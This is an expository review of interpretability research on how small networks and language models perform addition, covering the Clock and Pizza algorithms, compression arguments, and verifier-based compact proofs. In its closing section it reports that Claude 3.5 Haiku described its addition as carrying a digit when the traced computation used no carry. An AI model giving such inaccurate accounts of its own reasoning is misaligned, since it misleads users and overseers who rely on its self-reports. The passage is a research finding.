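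They then used the five frequencies to re-examine the network's training. A progress measure is a number computed from a network's internals that changes gradually as a mechanism forms, so it can reveal the mechanism before behaviour changes. One of their measures, restricted loss, is the loss when they keep only the five frequencies in the output. Another, excluded loss, is the loss on the training sums when they remove those frequencies.

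For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums, and removing the five frequencies didn't worsen its performance. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its loss on unseen sums stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to rely on the circles even for sums it had memorised. Its sudden improvement on unseen sums came after pass 9,400, as it lost its memorised answers. The likely cause is weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training and so favours solutions that need less total weight. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks didn't grok.

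This is good evidence that a gradual change lay behind the jump, but it could not have been used to predict the jump, because the researchers had to finish training before they knew which five frequencies to track. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive progress measures this way. The same review describes a later theory in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete under weight decay. That theory correctly predicted new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on too little data.

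### Averaging instead of adding

Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use the same circles differently, by working from the point halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 6 on the rim of the dial, that point lies in the direction of 210 degrees from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2.

The midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 30 degrees, directly opposite 210, and doubling 30 also gives 60. Every pair that adds to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza.

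The Pizza doesn't need to multiply one input by the other, because a network can approximately double an angle t using absolute values. The expression |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a similar one is close to sin 2t. For 8 + 6, this gives about 62.6 degrees instead of 60, but the closest position is still that of 2. Units that replace negative numbers with zero can easily compute absolute values.

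The two methods differ on 8 + 2. The Clock adds 240 and 60 degrees to get 300, which is 10. The Pizza fails if it has only this circle, because 8 and 2 are on opposite sides of the dial and their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction to double. The same happens with 7 + 1 and 9 + 3, whose answers are 8 and 0, so no later step could recover the answer from the midpoint.

More generally, if w is the angle of one step on a circle, the two methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

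Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. In a Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, the score of the right answer should therefore depend on how far apart the two inputs are.

### Two networks with perfect scores

Zhong and colleagues tested this on two one-layer transformers that had learned addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can adjust how much weight each input gets. In the other, the researchers fixed the attention so that both inputs always got the same weight.

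The researchers kept one circle in each network's codes for the inputs and removed the rest. The fixed-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero for pairs of inputs certain distances apart, as the Pizza predicts, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on distance. For the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

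Two other measures don't require removing anything. Gradient symmetry compares the effects of small changes to the two inputs' codes. In a Pizza network the effects should be the same, because the output depends only on the average of the codes, whereas in a Clock network the effect of changing one input depends on the other. Distance irrelevance is how much the right answer's score typically varies among input pairs with the same difference, divided by how much it varies among all pairs. It is close to zero if the difference almost completely determines the score.

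| Measurement | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With one circle, the fixed-attention network got only 32.8 per cent of the sums right. Other circles help because they put different pairs on opposite sides. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the circle with frequency 17, where their midpoint is 0.03 from the centre. On the network's other two main circles, their midpoint is 0.53 and 0.34 from the centre. Three more circles, which work best for pairs that are opposite on the main ones, brought the accuracy to 100 per cent.

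Each of these circles supplies a heuristic by Sasaki and colleagues' definition, yet the combined votes are right for every pair. Beckmann and Queloz describe Nanda and colleagues' network similarly. They consider its circuit a good example of a model grasping a principle, but they also see its five combined calculations as a glimpse of how language models pool many separate mechanisms. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found voting at a finer scale, among the individual units of two-layer networks. Each unit follows one frequency and gives a noisy signal, and the errors cancel because the units' waves are evenly shifted relative to one another.

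### How architecture changes the method

To find out what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers whose attention mixed the fixed and ordinary kinds. Networks tended to use the Pizza when their attention was mostly fixed and the Clock when it was mostly ordinary. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to favor the Clock. The researchers suggest that attention makes multiplication easier, while extra width mainly strengthens the other layers, which can easily compute absolute values. Near the boundary, a network might use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

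Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed a strict test for circular codes, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for future work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That seems fair for the networks researchers have analysed closely, but given these percentages, it is risky to assume that a new network uses circles.

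A Pizza network would also represent numbers as points on circles and rely on a few frequencies, and removing those frequencies would ruin its accuracy too. Most of the 2023 evidence for the Clock therefore supports the claim that the network uses circles much better than it supports a particular way of combining two points on them.

### The approximate Chinese remainder procedure

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us replace one modular sum with several smaller ones. For example, since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 8 + 6 modulo 12 by using remainders after division by 3 and by 4. When divided by 3, 8 and 6 leave 2 and 0, which add to 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11.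 When divided by 4, they leave 0 and 2, which also add to 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so the answer is 2.

A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split up like this, so the networks would need an approximate method. On the circle with frequency 17, the neighbours of 10 are 3 and 17, because seven steps make almost exactly two full turns. On the circle with frequency 3, its neighbours are 49 and 30. If the answer is 10, each circle favours 10 and the numbers near it on that circle. These groups differ from circle to circle, and only 10 is at the centre of all of them. McCracken and colleagues call the groups approximate cosets.

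They also worked out how many circles a network needs. Suppose it picks m frequencies at random and adds their scores with equal weight. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For an even chance of a 10 per cent margin, four frequencies are enough when n is 113, and 12 are enough when n is a million. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

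The researchers tested networks with one to four layers, both transformers and simpler networks without attention. When they replaced the activations with combinations of simple waves, many of the networks kept perfect accuracy across a wide range of training settings. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, networks of every design favoured frequencies that allow exact remainders. This preference is particularly good evidence because the Clock and the Pizza by themselves give no obvious reason to expect it.

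But the shared procedure is only a template. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard method of searching a network of points, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The template requires several circles that each favour a group containing the answer, but how a circle combines two numbers can vary. It does exclude a lookup table, for example. The researchers also found that networks with one hidden layer and no learned codes for the inputs are an exception to the logarithmic count. These networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and the researchers don't know why.

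### Whether the Clock exists

Later that year, some of the same researchers made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks even arrange their information in the same way.

They grouped the first-layer units by frequency and studied each group as a whole. A pure Clock would place the sums on the rim of a circle, while the Pizza's midpoints fill a disc. The researchers found the disc in both types of network, including one network of each type that they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. They concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

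The evidence for a shared disc is strong, since it covers hundreds of networks, but calling the two algorithms the same seems to go too far. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetry and distance irrelevance, neither measure always separated the two designs, but the averages differed clearly, especially for gradient symmetry. They also found that some first-layer units in the ordinary-attention networks partly follow a + b directly, as the Clock would require. Because the disc describes the input to the first-layer units and Zhong and colleagues' scores describe the network's final output, networks that start from similar discs could still differ in how much their answers depend on the distance between the inputs.

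### Choosing a level of detail

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites the Clock and the Pizza as proof that one task can have several algorithmic solutions. It also credits later work with unifying all known addition algorithms. Both statements can be true, because we can say which algorithm a network uses only after deciding how much detail distinguishes one algorithm from another.

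| Question about the network | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Does it answer every pair correctly? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it combine votes from several circles? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it multiply one input by the other? | Yes | No |
| Do opposite pairs fail if only one circle remains? | No | Yes |

Testing every pair answers only the first question. Ablating frequencies provides good evidence on the second but can't answer the third. There may be finer questions, such as how the units double an angle, which one later account describes as a form of numerical integration.

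Interchange interventions have the same limitation. Suppose a network uses a single 12-hour circle, and we replace the combined result for 8 + 6 with the one for 5 + 5. Under both the Clock and the Pizza, the answer should change from 2 to 10, so a successful swap would show that the network holds a usable sum but not how it computed it. If we use the result for 8 + 2 instead, the answer should still change to 10 under the Clock, but the Pizza should give no clear answer, because the midpoint between 8 and 2 is the centre of the circle. Distinguishing the methods requires swaps like the second, and an experimenter will only know to include them after deciding that the difference matters.

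## Evidence from compression

One line of instructions can generate all 12,769 answers to addition modulo 113. This short description seems to be evidence that a network which gives those answers has found the rule, but only if it also applies to the network's method.

### Counting the bits

The minimum description length principle turns the usual preference for simple accounts into arithmetic. It tells us to choose the account of some data that has the smallest total length, in bits:

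L(data) = L(hypothesis) + L(data given the hypothesis)

The last term is the length of the information we must add to the hypothesis to recover the data exactly. For a rule, the added information is mainly a list of exceptions. A vague hypothesis is short but needs a long list, while one that covers every detail may be as long as the data.

The most direct way to describe addition modulo 113 is to list the answer for every pair of inputs. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so it takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits, and all 12,769 answers take about 87,087 bits. In many programming languages the rule can be written as (a+b)%113, where % gives the remainder after division. At eight bits each, those nine characters take 72 bits, and the rule has no exceptions to list.

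Suppose a network gets some of the sums wrong, and we describe its actual answers by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. Each exception takes about 13.6 bits to identify the pair and 6.8 bits to give the network's answer, for a total of 20.4 bits. With 100 exceptions, the rule and the list together take about 2,100 bits, and the table is still 41 times as long. The table becomes the shorter description at about 4,256 exceptions, a third of all the entries.

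That threshold depends on how we write the list. Listing the exceptions one by one wastes bits when there are many, because their order carries no information. With the shortest code, the rule and its exceptions take fewer bits than the table as long as the network gets more than about 2 per cent of the sums right (guessing would get 0.9 per cent). A rule can therefore be a better description than a table even for a network that breaks the rule most of the time.

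Exceptions that have a pattern can also become part of the rule. If the network answers 0 whenever the two numbers are equal, listing those errors takes about 2,300 bits, but adding a clause to the program takes only 120.

### Answers, weights and computation

People who say that a network has compressed its task might mean that the function it computes has a short description, that its weights can be compressed, or that its internal computation has a short description. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the others.

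A short description of the function specifies only the answers. A lookup table that stores all 12,769 sums gives the same answers as a device that adds, so the same nine characters describe the behaviour of both.

Weights that compress well don't reveal the method either. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add modulo 59, in which a single layer of 512 units has 131,072 weights on its incoming and outgoing connections. The table of answers takes about 20,500 bits, so the weights would take six times as much space even at one bit each. The weights might compress a great deal, but so would a file containing the lookup table, since a short program can regenerate it, and a device that uses the table would still be looking up its answers. Conversely, giving random weights to units that have no effect on the output would make the network's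 file harder to compress without changing the calculation.

A short description of the internal computation covers what the network's parts do and how they combine to produce the answer. Only this kind of description bears directly on how the network computes. Its content matters as much as its length, because a lookup table can also be described briefly and accurately as "find the entry for this pair and read it out."

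A table of sums and a procedure for adding differ in how much we have to check. Any entry in the table could be wrong without affecting the others, so we have to check every one. For the carrying procedure, we need to check only the 100 single-digit sums and the instruction to carry, however many pairs of numbers it covers.

### Real patterns and succinct algorithms

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used compression as a test of whether a pattern is real. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) states his criterion as requiring that a real pattern in data have a description that is shorter than a full listing and supports reliable prediction. Addition is a real pattern in the answers of any network that adds well.

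But a pattern in behaviour can be real even if the mechanism that produces it is complicated. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about language in minds and networks, points out that beliefs and desires are standard examples of real patterns and are notoriously complex underneath. (Claims that a model has a goal often rest on a short description of its behaviour too.)

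*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, because the compressed description must also capture regularities that persist in new data. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) considers the objection that a program for making .zip files compresses a text without understanding it. It replies that the program uses real structure in the text (repeated strings and common symbols) but never identifies what the text is about. Compression alone therefore doesn't show what has been understood. The 500 cues also compress the 10,000 two-digit sums by using real structure, but that structure doesn't include carrying.

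*Mathematical Informatics* asks whether a program has an algorithm much shorter than itself, and requires this short description to correspond to the program's own steps. A program implements an algorithm if we can build the program by replacing each step in the algorithm's diagram with code that carries it out. For example, one version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers obtains a remainder by repeated subtraction, while another has taking the remainder as a single step. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the less detailed one, but not vice versa. One program can thus have several algorithms at different levels of detail, as a Pizza network does.

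This proposal needs a limit on how much a single step may contain. If "compute the answer" counts as a step, every program has a one-step algorithm. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, discuss a similar problem, which is that describing part of a network as "a mathematical function" is true but uninformative. They apply the minimum description length formula to explanations, treating the network's behaviour as the data. They require each part's description to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a chosen tolerance, and prefer the shortest explanation that meets this requirement. An accurate summary of the network's answers would fail the requirement if it didn't describe the parts.

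### Proofs that use an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures an explanation by how much work it saves in proving that a network is accurate. A program called a verifier examines the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The record of its run serves as the proof, so a faster verifier gives a more compact proof. The verifier may use an explanation to decide which calculations to skip, but its guarantee must be true even if the explanation is false.

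A verifier can compute a lower bound on a network's accuracy without an explanation of how the network works. It can always return zero, which is a valid bound for every network but a useless one. It can also run the network on every possible input and return the exact accuracy, but this takes too long for most networks. A good explanation should let a verifier return a bound close to the exact accuracy in much less time.

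A verifier can use an explanation safely by building an idealised network that follows it exactly. Suppose the idealised network always scores the right answer at least 5 points above any other, and the verifier calculates from the weights that each of the real network's scores is within 2 points of the idealised one. The right answer's lead can then shrink by at most 4 points, so the real network must also be right. If the explanation is wrong, the two networks' scores will probably differ too much to guarantee this, and the verifier will not count the affected inputs as correct.

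Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number below it, and then copy what they attend to. The researchers wrote 102 verifiers that use different amounts of this explanation. Three of them show the trade-off:

| What the verifier uses | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
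|---|---|---|
| No explanation, every input tested | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| How the network attends and copies, as well | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second verifier relies on a mathematical fact about networks of this design. If such a network is correct on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the longer list of sequences that mix those numbers. The third verifier treats many of the smaller numbers as a group because they receive so little of the network's attention.

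The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is only approximately true, and the verifier has to use the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out. Removing a technique that exploits how little some parts of the calculation vary lowered the 70 per cent guarantee to 35 per cent, with almost no change in the amount of arithmetic. Among verifiers that simplify the attention pattern, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention was closer to the simplified form. More accurate explanations therefore gave better guarantees for the same amount of computation.

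The verifier proves only that the network is accurate. We still have to infer that it works as the explanation says. This inference is strong if the guarantee is tight and the verifier is much faster than testing every input, since it is hard to see how a badly mistaken explanation could save so much work.

### How a Pizza network doubles an angle

When Zhong and colleagues described the Pizza algorithm, they ran one layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles an angle. Yip and colleagues point out that this treats the layer as a black box, and they explain how the layer does the doubling.

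Each unit in the layer mostly follows one wave, with its own starting point, or phase, φ. Let w be the angle of one step on the circle. Leaving aside a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs a and b, the unit's activation is cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ), or zero if this is negative. The unit contributes to the score of each candidate answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ), which doubles the phase. The units' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

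Adding up these contributions is like estimating the area under a curve by dividing it into thin rectangles, with one rectangle for each unit. With infinitely many units, the total for a full turn would be exactly

∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)).

The left side contains half the angle of the sum, and the right side contains the whole angle. The total is greatest when c is the correct answer.

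This explanation also allows a faster check. The error of the rectangles depends on how far apart the phases are and how steeply the curve can rise or fall, so a verifier can bound it by going through the units once, without running any sums. For the four circles in the main network, the guaranteed limits on the error were 48 to 70 per cent of the correct total, while the real errors were only 3 to 5 per cent. A limit below 100 per cent shows that the explanation helps to bound the error, but these limits are more than ten times too high because Yip and colleagues had no quick way to calculate how gaps between some rectangles cancel overlaps between others.

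The explanation applied to many but not all of the 151 trained networks. In 100 of them, each unit's input and output had the same main frequency, as the explanation requires. In those 100 networks, 82 per cent of the circles had real errors below 10 per cent.

Examining the layer also showed that its units carry weaker waves at twice their main frequency, which the Pizza account leaves out. These waves help most when the two inputs are almost opposite on the circle, where the Pizza alone would fail. In the main network, the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in the output scores, while the Pizza formula explained 86 per cent. A network can therefore use the Pizza for most of its calculation and still produce scores that look more like the Clock's.

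### Two explanations of the same network

A disagreement about a related task shows what compact proofs can add to other evidence. Like modular addition, the task uses a group, which is a set of operations that we can combine and undo. Here the operations are the 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five items. The network receives two permutations as arbitrary symbols and must name the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 14,400 ordered pairs, and the order usually matters.

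One way to test a candidate answer is to carry out both permutations, undo the candidate, and count how many items are back where they started. All five are back if the candidate is right, and at most three if it is wrong, because one item can't be out of place by itself. The same test works with square tables of numbers called matrices. Each permutation has a matrix, multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation, and the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal is the number of items that stay in place.

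Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that networks with one hidden layer look up a matrix for each input, multiply the matrices, and score each candidate by the diagonal sum. Their main network used two kinds of matrix. The first has four rows and columns, and its diagonal sum is one less than the number of items the permutation leaves in place. The second is a single number, which is 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

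Their evidence resembled Nanda and colleagues' evidence for circles in modular addition. The two diagonal sums explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the output scores. The learned codes for the inputs could have used 120 dimensions but used only 17, the number needed for the entries of the two matrices. The researchers could also recover the entries of the product matrix from the hidden units. Removing the part of the activations corresponding to the larger product matrix raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, above the 4.79 expected from random guessing.

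Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same network design and task but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a typical unit receives only a few distinct values from each input. All permutations that share some property, such as moving the first item to the fifth place, give the unit the same value. These sets are called cosets.

A unit can use these values to follow one item through both permutations. Suppose it tests whether the item that starts in place 1 ends in place 5. One permutation moves the item to some middle place, and the other moves the contents of some place to place 5. The item ends in place 5 only if these are the same place. To check this, the unit can assign the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one input and the opposite values for the other. The two values add up to zero only if the places match.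 A positive total activates the unit, which rules out place 5 for that item. Because the unit turns negative totals into zero, other units with the signs reversed have to cover those cases. Testing all 25 combinations of starting and ending places identifies the permutation.

Over 99.2 per cent of the units in the researchers' 228 networks showed some concentration on cosets. The researchers then intervened on 128 networks trained on permutations of five items. Reversing the signs of the values from both inputs left accuracy at 100 per cent, while reversing the signs from only one input reduced it to zero, as the account predicts. Replacing the operation that sets negative totals to zero with one that makes them positive lowered the loss. The researchers regarded this result as strange, and the matrix account does not predict it.

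Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well. The diagonal sum measures how many items the candidate and the right answer send to the same place, and units that track individual items would produce similar scores. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the one-by-one matrix that marks a permutation as even or odd.

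### A proof that combines the two

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both accounts describe individual units correctly but do not explain how the units work together. A small set of vectors, or arrows in space, connects the two accounts. For permutations of five items, the main set has five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions, one for each item. Each permutation's matrix rearranges the arrows within the set. The network's values therefore come from matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues said. They are also the same for all permutations that move a particular arrow to the same position, which produces the cosets that Stander and colleagues saw.

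The full circuit has units for every pair of arrows, so a set of five arrows needs at least 25 units. These units all measure the arrows along one shared direction. With this arrangement, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, not on which two permutations produced that answer. If an idealised network of this type gets one pair of inputs right, it gets all 14,400 right.

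The account also explains why networks in the earlier results learned one kind of four-by-four matrix more often than another. The smallest set of arrows for the common kind has five arrows, while the smallest for the other has ten and needs at least 100 units. More generally, the ranking of matrices by how often networks learn them follows the size of these sets rather than the size of the matrices.

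Wu and colleagues then turned their explanation into a verifier. It builds the idealised network, tests it on a single pair, and calculates how far the real network can differ from it. On 100 networks trained on permutations of five items, the verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The verifier should save more time on larger groups, because its running time grows with the square of the number of permutations, while the time to test every pair grows with the cube.

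A verifier based on the coset account could not guarantee accuracy above 0 per cent for any network, because the account leaves many details of the weights unspecified and the verifier has to assume the worst case for them. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, since it does not describe how the units carry out the multiplication.

The new verifier also returned zero for about half the networks. The researchers found that many of these departed from their explanation, either by not using one shared direction or by lacking units for some pairs of arrows. In the 55 per cent of networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. All 100 networks had the properties that the earlier papers described, so the failed proofs revealed differences between them that the earlier evidence had not shown.

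Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and the results were in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the account, but the fact that it passed them was weak evidence for it. Compact proofs have roughly the opposite strengths. A fast proof with a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero is weak evidence against one, because a verifier based on a sound explanation may be more cautious than necessary. For example, the coset account was partly right, but its guarantee was zero.

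### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language. In a language that had "quus" as a basic operation, quus would be shorter to state than plus. The usual reply is that adding a program of fixed length lets us translate between two languages, so the choice of language makes little difference when there are enough data. This reply works well when we compare addition with its answer table, because the rule would still be about 86,000 bits shorter even if we needed 1,000 bits to define addition. But when we compare two short rules, a difference of a few dozen bits could disappear or reverse in another language.

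Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the goals and abilities of the person who has to understand it, so they measure complexity from the structure of the network itself. Compact proofs partly avoid this dependence by using computing time as the measure. However, Gross and colleagues do not count the length of the human argument that the verifier is sound, since it is small compared with the weights. A verifier can therefore rely on a lot of mathematics that is not included in the measure.

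### Small errors in large networks

Every proof described here concerns a very small network. In a larger one, the parts that an explanation leaves out could together ruin the guarantee, even if each is unimportant. Suppose an explanation describes each of 20 layers to within 10 per cent, and the errors multiply. In the worst case, the result is too large by a factor of 1.1^20, or about 6.7. If the errors were independent and as likely to be high as low, they would mostly cancel, and the result would typically be off by about 45 per cent. A sound verifier has to allow for the worst case unless it can prove that the errors cancel.

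When Gross and colleagues replaced three of the matrices in a single attention layer with close approximations, the worst-case error for the combined calculation was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which might work for larger networks but would no longer be proofs. For now, the absence of a compact proof for a large network is very weak evidence about whether it follows a rule.

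### Networks without a short explanation

A more basic objection is that a network's real computation may not be short, in which case preferring short explanations will lead us to a false one. *Mathematical Informatics* argues that most large programs have no succinct algorithm. There are 2^1,000,000 programs of a million bits but fewer than 2^1,001 descriptions of 1,000 bits or less. If a fixed procedure turns each description into one program, almost none of these programs has a description that short. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* also doubts that research on networks will identify clean algorithms, and notes that brains are unlikely to contain them either.

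The minimum description length principle can be applied even if a network has no short explanation. It adds the length of an explanation of the network's internal states to the length of the corrections that explanation needs, so if every short explanation needs a very long list of corrections, a longer one may do better. The harder problem is that we can't tell when to stop looking for a short explanation. Finding one that works proves that it exists, but there is no general method for showing that a network has none.

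The counting argument also applies only to programs picked at random, and training does not pick networks that way. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that take seven bits and return one in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Such a function has 128 inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity increased. They measured complexity by how well a standard compression method could shorten the function's list of 128 answers.

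They then trained networks on half of the inputs. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than guessing on the other half. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple. To check that the preference for simplicity was responsible, the researchers weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. These networks still fit the training data perfectly but made many more mistakes on new inputs when the target was simple. Both types did badly when the target was very complex.

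Description length gives us a reason to adjust the starting odds before we test a network. Suppose two functions fit the training data equally well, and each extra bit of description halves a function's probability. If one function's description is 20 bits shorter, that function starts out about a million times as likely as the other. If one function is addition and the other is addition with a long list of arbitrary exceptions, the odds strongly favour addition.

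But these odds are for functions, and a lookup table and a carrying procedure that give the same answers compute the same function, so Mingard and colleagues' results don't show which is more likely. The simplest function that fits the training data also isn't always the intended one. In their experiments, the networks with the stronger preference for simplicity most often learned functions simpler than the target.

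## Do language models add by rule or by heuristics?

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, unlike the small networks trained only on modular addition. Researchers studying their internals have reached different conclusions about how they add. One group found a bag of heuristics, another found a version of the Clock, which adds numbers as angles, and a third found two parallel calculations whose results are combined at the end.

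All three verdicts concern answers given in one step. A language model writes text in chunks called tokens, producing one token with each pass through the network. Llama 3 8B has a single token for every number below 1,000, so it has to answer 226 − 68 in one pass and cannot write down one digit before working out the next. The models tested date from 2021 to 2024. Research from 2026 covers newer models, longer numbers and written working, and it complicates all three verdicts.

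### A bag of heuristics

The phrase comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, in which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They used short questions that the models answered correctly, such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they replaced one component's activations at a time with its activations from another question, such as "21 + 17 =".

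In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. MLP layers, which process each position separately, then produce the answer. With every other component set to its average activation, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations, where faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. In each of the later MLP layers, 200 units, about 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough to compute the answer.

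The researchers plotted each unit's activation against the two numbers in the question and often saw a simple pattern. One unit was most active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the tokens in that range. Other units responded to the size of one number, or to whether it was even. The researchers then automatically compared the questions that most activated each unit with the questions that each type of heuristic should cover, and counted the unit as an example of a type if the overlap was above 60 per cent. By this standard, 91 per cent of the top 3,200 units for each operation matched a type of heuristic.

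Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy on the questions that type should cover by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, and did less damage to other questions. The model could still answer most questions, partly because several types support each answer. When the researchers instead switched off 25 units per layer, chosen from every type relevant to a particular question, Pythia's accuracy fell close to zero. This was true throughout the part of training they examined, and the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

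These ablations are good evidence that the units matter for the questions their labels predict, but weaker evidence against an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types by what people can recognise in a plot, and the parts of an algorithm might fit the same types. For example, a unit that follows a wave repeating every ten numbers is most active for answers with one particular last digit, so it would count as a heuristic even if it were part of a Clock.

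### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that such a Clock exists. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and two models that Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent.

GPT-J's internal representation of a number has one part that grows steadily with the number and others that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Each repeating part forms a circle, and combining it with the steadily growing part gives a helix, the shape of a corkscrew.

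We can add 36 and 59 on these circles by adding their angles. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each step is 36 degrees, so the two numbers are at 216 and 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. All four circles return to the same position after 100 numbers, so the steadily growing part has to distinguish 95 from 195.

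To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and then replaced its activations with those the helix predicts for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they restored the real activations. A polynomial curve with the same number of components raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not work.

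GPT-J's attention heads bring the two helices to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider the helix for the sum compelling evidence of the Clock, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They add that the Clock could be one of several methods working together, and that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama, the most accurate of the three models.

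The study could not isolate the step that distinguishes the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, which also produces the sum on circles. It is therefore better evidence about how these models store numbers than about how they combine them.

### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They described the model's activations in terms of features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, and followed how one feature influences another.

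One path used the numbers' approximate sizes and activated a feature for sums near 92. The other used only the last digits. Its feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for sums that end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The calculation they traced has no carry. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. The trace is incomplete, so there could be a carry elsewhere in the model. Still, the reply is poor evidence about the method, since the model would probably have learned to give the same reply whatever method it used.

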